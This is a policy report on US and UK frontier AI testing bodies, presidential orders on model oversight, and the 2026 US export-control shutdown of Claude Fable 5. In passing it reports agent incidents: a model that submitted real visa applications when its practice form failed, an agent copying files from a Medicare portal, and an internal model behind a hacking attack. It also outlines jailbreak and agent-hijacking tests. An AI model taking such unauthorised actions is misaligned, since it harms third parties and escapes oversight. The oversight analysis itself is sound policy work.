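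The funding gap will probably widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in its October 2026 Budget, nearly two years of the institute's current funding. The Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The sums under discussion in Washington are mostly smaller. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allows. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but Transformer judged in July that a dispute over another provision had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

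The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, this was partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

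In June administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order on AI security into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the centre for publishing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses to avoid them, and asked the officials to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible.

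The pause was partial, as NIST released the centre's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July. It therefore seems to apply mainly to American models. The public had no right to information about tests of those models anyway, since the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The pause still matters because, without reports on American models, Congress and outside researchers cannot tell whether the centre is finding problems that developers leave unfixed.

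### The UK institute's findings and influence

The British government founded its testing institute in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and recruiting strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, which has an interest in showing that the money was well spent.

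Better evidence comes from the system cards that developers usually publish when they release a model, which describe its abilities, risks and testing. Transformer compared the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with that for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. The obvious explanation is that the US centre has less money and fewer staff. It does not lack permission to test, because both companies have voluntary agreements with it. However, developers decide what to include in a system card, and the US centre may have reported findings that the companies or the government kept private.

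The institute also has closer links to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators. On 30 November 2026 the government published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the letter as a briefing on growing risks, and attributes Burnham's warning that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent with the institute, but no law allowed him to require it.

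A committee of MPs wants to change that. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's expertise but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if the institute tested a model thoroughly and concluded that it was dangerous, the developer could still release it.

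| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million (roughly $86 million), before the extra £120 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Legal basis | Not a regulator; no law on frontier AI safety gives it powers | No law defines its duties; it began under a 2023 executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025 |
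| Access to models | Developers' consent | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
| Link to the head of government | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister | Staff asked to report informally to a White House office |

### What a pre-release test involves

No British or American law prescribes the content of a pre-release test. A developer that plans to release a model usually gives the testers access to it first, normally through a copy that runs on the company's own computers, so the weights never leave the company. In their 2024 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the US centre access to their major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026,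 and that it had by then renegotiated the first two. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department then removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation.

The testers decide which risks to examine. According to NIST's official web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre gives priority to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and leads only unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency has a leading role in classified testing of models' cyber abilities, which takes place outside the centre.

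The testers measure what the model can do by giving it tasks of varying difficulty, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software. They usually run each task several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and compare the results with those of older models. They then attack the model's safeguards. Some write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Others try agent hijacking, in which they hide instructions in a web page or file to see whether an agent obeys them. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix before release.

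Testers of AI agents have to examine more than the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. Kapoor said testers still have no standard process for judging how safely agents act in the real world.

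CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a recent example of such a test. The Chinese company Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the centre did not need the company's consent. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

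These comparisons are fairly precise, at least for overall ability, because the centre places models on a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. A gap of a few months between an American and a Chinese model can therefore be expressed as a difference in how often each succeeds.

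NIST (2026) says that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. It adds that people who run such a model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards.

The assessment also gives a rough value for the second delay in the delay model, the time staff need to understand a problem. The centre finished its report 22 days after the AI model's release, and NIST published it nine days later. This was a routine report by a small staff with other work to do, so an emergency assessment might go faster. But an assessment of a possible attack by a company's unreleased agents might take longer, because the testers would be seeing the system for the first time.

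### What testers cannot see

A pre-release test covers one model, for a limited time, in situations that the testers have designed. The June 2026 executive order, for example, asks companies to give the government a 30-day window. The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of covered models is too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. The developer can also change the model after the test ends.

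The testers do not normally see how the company's staff use the model, what happened during its training, or the logs of its agents' past actions. Most of the 2026 incidents occurred in these areas. If OpenAI never planned to release the internal model it named as the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, that model would not have been due for a pre-release test. Even a model that is later released to customers may be used inside the company for months before the testers receive it.

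The British MPs list the lack of controls on internal deployment, training and containment as a separate gap from access to models. A law that guaranteed the institute a copy of every model a month before release would close the access gap but would not create those controls.

The date a developer hands over a model for testing affects whether the government can act in time. In the earlier hypothetical example, officials needed 45 days to understand a report, decide and enforce an order, so they had to receive the report by day 75 to prevent a harm on day 120. The same deadline applies to the model. If the developer waits until day 90, the order takes effect on day 135, 15 days too late. This schedule also assumes that another part of government can issue the order, because neither the UK institute nor the US centre has that power.

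Unlike incident reports, pre-release tests let testers provoke a dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. An outside tester may also find a jailbreak that the company's own staff missed, and the UK institute's published successes are of this kind. Tests are much less suited to finding an agent that has already broken into a health agency's website.

### Whether staff or access is the tighter limit

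Commentators disagree about which shortage governments should fix first, and some think it is the shortage of skilled people. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector because it has too little technical talent and funding and its procurement is slow. She is writing about the government's own use of AI, but she recommends higher pay and faster hiring partly so that agencies can test AI systems independently. She adds that officials cannot build this capacity during a crisis because recruiting, vetting and training staff takes time. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. The company stands to benefit, since a testing body without legal powers can lend credibility to a model but cannot stop its release.

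The opposing view is that more staff would not help much without rights. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the UK institute depends on seeing the most advanced models before release, and that this way of working has come under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. Transformer doubts that even a budget as large as the UK institute's would give the US centre the authority to do its job, because neither the developers nor the rest of the government must act on its findings. The Commons committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or forbid a release.

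Developers might show the institute more if it remained a technical adviser and a separate regulator issued the orders. This advantage would shrink if the regulator relied on the institute's findings, as the committee intends, because developers would soon learn that anything they showed the institute could lead to an order against them.

The evidence favours the first view for models that developers hand over. OpenAI and Anthropic let both governments test their models, but the system cards report findings only from the better-staffed body. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so staff and computing power are nearly the only limits on testing it.

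For internal use, access is clearly a tighter limit than staffing. As far as is publicly known, the UK institute discovered none of the 2026 incidents despite its larger staff, because it was not looking at the systems in which they happened. In the example above, if the testers receive the model on day 90 and extra staff cut the time needed to understand it from 30 days to 10, the order takes effect on day 115, just in time. If they receive the model on day 100, even the larger team is too late. A right of access from the first day of internal use would let a slow team examine the model and secure an order by day 45, although some warning signs appear only after weeks of use.

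Testing bodies would need more staff and computing power to make use of internal records. OpenAI's search through its own logs cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the US centre's regular budget would last less than 20 days, and the UK institute's less than six months. Neither body could afford to repeat such a search for several developers at once. Officials would have to let each developer search its own logs and then check samples of the results themselves, which requires a right to the records and enough staff who know what to sample.

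A British right of access would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition for selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover a model that a company uses only in California. The US government has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers but has the smaller testing body.

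### Moving the US centre closer to the White House

The US centre's new link to the White House began before the Associated Press report. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a story in The Information, says that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to co-manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

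Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's experience in June partly supports their view. Its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the government took the model offline, but Transformer reported that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior advisers and business leaders with access to the president. If such people make the decisions, a tester with an office near them is more likely to influence the outcome. In the delay model, a closer link to them would shorten decision time, which more staff or access cannot do.

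Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The US testing centre's mandate is already mixed. According to its web page, it is meant to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards.

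Both sides can find support in the centre's recent history. The White House removed one director and administration officials paused the public reports while the centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department, so its distance from the White House gave it little protection. The two White House officials had apparently been co-managing the centre for about two months when the government overrode or ignored its technical work in June. Close White House involvement therefore did not give the centre much influence either, though one case is thin evidence.

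The UK institute's example suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and keep some independence. Leung advises the prime minister, and the government still published the institute's letter to him. A law could give the US centre something similar. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's duties into statute, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and would commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In the meantime, the transfer of three senior officials could slow testing because the centre has so few staff.

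## Two US presidential orders on frontier models, 2023 and 2026

The US testing centre sees only what developers agree to show it, but in October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training plans and safety tests. President Trump cancelled the order almost fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he instead set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can let the government examine certain models shortly before release.

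### Biden's reporting duty

A president cannot impose a duty on private companies without a law that allows it. For Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary to carry out the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence.

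Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Each company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
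- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done about the problems.

Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

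The 2023 order provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. It also covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under 12 days, though real clusters run more slowly. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it has to report.

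### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau argued that defence manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable, hard to steal and safe from misuse by adversaries.

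Companies would have emailed the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 days. A company would have had another 14 days to complete an inadequate response and seven to clarify a complete one. If it used each period in full once, and the bureau replied on the same day each time, officials would have had complete answers 51 days after the notification. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a law firm's commentary, warned that companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

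The bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not publish how many companies replied or what they wrote. It treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the threshold for models. Most of what it learned about training runs above that threshold was therefore probably about planned runs. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the reports changed any official decision.

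The proposed rule would have given officials early notice of training, since a run planned more than three months ahead would appear in a notification before it began. It was less suited to incidents, which the bureau's questions did not have to cover. The 2026 Medicare breach shows how much would have depended on timing. If the rule had been in force and had applied to OpenAI, the notification due on 15 July would have come 26 days after an OpenAI agent copied files from the Australian portal, before the company is known to have noticed. If the bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, two days after OpenAI documented the breach internally. If one of those questions had covered such incidents, US officials could have learned of the breach 27 days before Australia did. Without such a question, the next notification would have been due on 15 October,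 five weeks after OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

The duty also gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release, so they would have needed another law to act on what they learned.

Public comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but none is known to have been issued. The Congressional Research Service confirms that Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so a later president could use the Defense Production Act to impose a similar duty as long as the act remains in force.

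### Section 3 of Trump's order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after the repeal. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks against cyberattacks. In Section 3, which deals with frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

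The test measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. It does not cover biological risks or a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define any further. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. Mingyan Liu reads it as giving the director both jobs in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

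Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Developers and officials choose these partners together. The partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public gets it. Under the order, the government's early access period ends when the first partners receive the model, although Defense One (2026) described it as access before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allows three days is still within the framework.

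Section 3 of the 2026 order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This only prevents officials from using Section 3 as the basis for such a requirement, though Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes it as an explicit ban. Officials kept their powers under other laws, and ten days later the administration used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline. A developer also could not easily enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

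| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models included | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ with mainly biological data | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Timing depends on | Training, current or planned | Planned release to trusted partners |
| What officials get | Information on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
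| Internal use | Not listed, though the proposed rule let officials ask about any safety matter | Only if the developer volunteers the model |
| Status | Rescinded on 20 January 2025 | In force, with the framework unpublished in mid-October 2026 |

### Why a clock set by release misses internal use

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on day 0 and plans to give it to trusted partners on day 120 and to the public on day 150. The government's 30 days begin on day 90 at the earliest. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for three months.

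If the developer postpones the release to partners by two months, the government's access also moves back two months, to day 150. If it never releases the model, the 30-day period never starts, even for a system like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, whose hacking abilities are what the classified test measures. Developers with the strongest commercial reasons to keep a system in-house would therefore be the last to show it to the government.

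Volunteering a model early is the only way around this. Developers planning a release have a reason to do so, because an unexpected designation could disrupt the launch, but those with no release planned gain little from it. Companies asked for enough clarity to know in advance whether the rules would apply to future models, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios.

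### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Defense One attributed the withdrawal to industry complaints of overregulation. Both explanations may be right, since companies that want less regulation often point to China. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days. Arnold & Porter considered the core of the draft intact because the classified review had survived.

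The actual reduction may be smaller than 60 days. Defense One reported that the draft's 90-day period ended at public release, whereas the signed order's period ends at release to trusted partners. In the example above, access would have opened on day 60 under the draft and opens on day 90 under the signed order, a loss of 30 days.

Those 30 days could still determine whether officials act in time to prevent a harm. If officials need 45 days to act, as in the earlier example, access on day 60 would let them act by day 105, in time to prevent a harm on day 120. Access on day 90 would delay action until day 135, which would be too late.

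### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had met its deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News also relied on an official's word that the work was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to tportal, the criteria for covered models and the methods for testing them were to be available only to the developers and researchers who needed them. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts either.

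OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. But they and Meta had not yet seen the details of the final version when the White House invited companies to a briefing, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to take part in the framework.

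The administration had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether developers that join may still share models with foreign governments. The UK institute depends on developers' consent for its own tests, so it could lose access to American models if such sharing were restricted.

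As far as is publicly known, the administration has not named the companies that have joined. The White House official said only that the administration was working with many more than the three best-known developers. Some cooperation began before the framework existed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process over the preceding eight weeks, including a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. De Mooy thinks the companies went along because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the government had more effective leverage over releases than the order nominally gave it.

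### The case for and against the voluntary approach

The administration's main argument is that compulsory rules would slow American companies down. Trump wrote in the order that the government refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best and most secure technology in use quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

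The US testing centre's July assessment put GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, about four months behind American models in cyber abilities and six months behind overall, which suggests that American developers would keep their lead through a short review. A 30-day review would use up only a small part of that lead, and the developer could train its next model in the meantime. The withdrawn 90-day version would have put the lead at more risk, because three months is most of a four-month lead and a Chinese company may have better models that it has not released.

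A voluntary framework can also start quickly. Officials finished this one in 60 days, whereas the Commerce Department had not finished its quarterly reporting rule almost fifteen months after Biden's order. But compulsion did not cause all of that delay, since the bureau sent out its mandatory survey within 88 days. Speed is therefore a better reason to keep a request for information simple than to make it voluntary.

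The shorter window may have made participation more attractive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent shares information only if the principal's choice would leave him nearly as well off as his own. A company that risks losing 30 days of sales is more likely to cooperate than one that risks 90. Companies also have less to fear for their trade secrets if the government must protect them. The Congressional Research Service has warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. Biden's order created a similar risk by requiring companies to describe how they secured their weights.

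The critic De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle and does not ask officials to publish their tests, but she wants a public threshold alongside the classified ones. For decades US export rules have listed encryption key lengths and processor speeds, so companies could see whether the rules applied to them while the government's methods stayed secret. A threshold based on computing power or on a model's abilities could do the same for AI.

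The secret threshold is a practical problem for the government too. Officials must test a model to find out whether it is covered, but they can test it only if the developer brings it to them, and the developer cannot check a classified threshold. An honest company could therefore build a covered model without knowing it. Under Biden's order, companies could check by comparing their own computing records with a published number.

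Liu objects that one agency both writes the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since hospitals and utilities currently have no way to judge whether they qualify. Using independent assessors would take extra time, and the window is only 30 days.

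The security agencies are also potential customers for the models they assess. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing them to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. This could make them stricter about security, or more reluctant to delay a model they want to use. Liu's proposal would partly address this interest.

The government would not learn about internal deployment from a published threshold or independent assessors alone, since a company could still keep a model to itself.

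### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Clayton, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump did not say what authority it would have. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than conventional regulation.

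In the group's first case, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in internal testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had told it to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one online. The applications date from May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The public learned of it about five months after the first applications.

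The task force responded by telling developers they must disclose such incidents immediately. According to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

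Less than two years after Trump abolished compulsory reports, his administration was asking for faster and more specific ones, though no law required them. The White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group is to examine how existing reporting channels work and what the government can do with its current powers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the group's members met the companies that had signed the September White House accord and set dates for outside auditors and internal controls.

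Immediate reporting would shorten the time between a company's discovery and the government's, but as the Medicare case showed, it cannot help before the company notices. Michael's system would therefore also have to require companies to search their logs promptly. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more hopeful about industry self-regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that it can work if companies collaborate with the government and others with a stake in AI.

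Congress could make reporting compulsory again. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both parties after November's elections. But he expects a strong standalone AI law to be difficult to pass, because Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators to join them. A reporting duty passed by Congress would be harder to remove than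 Biden's, because no president could cancel it on his first day in office.

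## The June 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary reviews, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide less than five hours after receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. This is the clearest evidence that a government can stop a frontier model in practice.

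Most of the details come from Anthropic or people close to it. Officials have confirmed the main events, but the department kept its letter confidential, and much of the government's side comes from anonymous officials.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for unrestricted public release. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, who used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack.

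Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

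The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Jassy added that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

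Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Four members of Congress later asked the Commerce Department when it had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

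Anthropic did not withdraw the models, and at 5.21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, in any country, could access either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that evening after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

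The four delays in the delay model together took less than four days. Officials heard of the jailbreak within about two days of the release, demanded a withdrawal within about another day, and had the models offline within five hours of the letter. Enforcement was quick because customers use these models over the internet, on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. No government could have recalled an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 in the same way, because users have their own copies.

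### Eighteen days under the controls

By 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated the same day asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Talks with the government reached an impasse on 16 June but later resumed. Officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two White House offices took part.

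Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but a US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes insufficient and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls on Fable 5 remained and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

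The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick confirmed the decision, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The government took about a day to stop the models and another 18 days to decide that both could return. Officials did much of the work of understanding the danger after they had acted. That makes sense when a danger might be urgent, and a shutdown is easy to reverse, but this one hurt the models' users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost it for two weeks.

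### Why using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under these rules, with which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation needed for a new rule.

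The bureau has regularly used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it had never written one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national in the world. It also sent the letter without a review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the rules did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

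If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. Foreign persons include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to India if she is on a temporary visa, but not if she has a green card.

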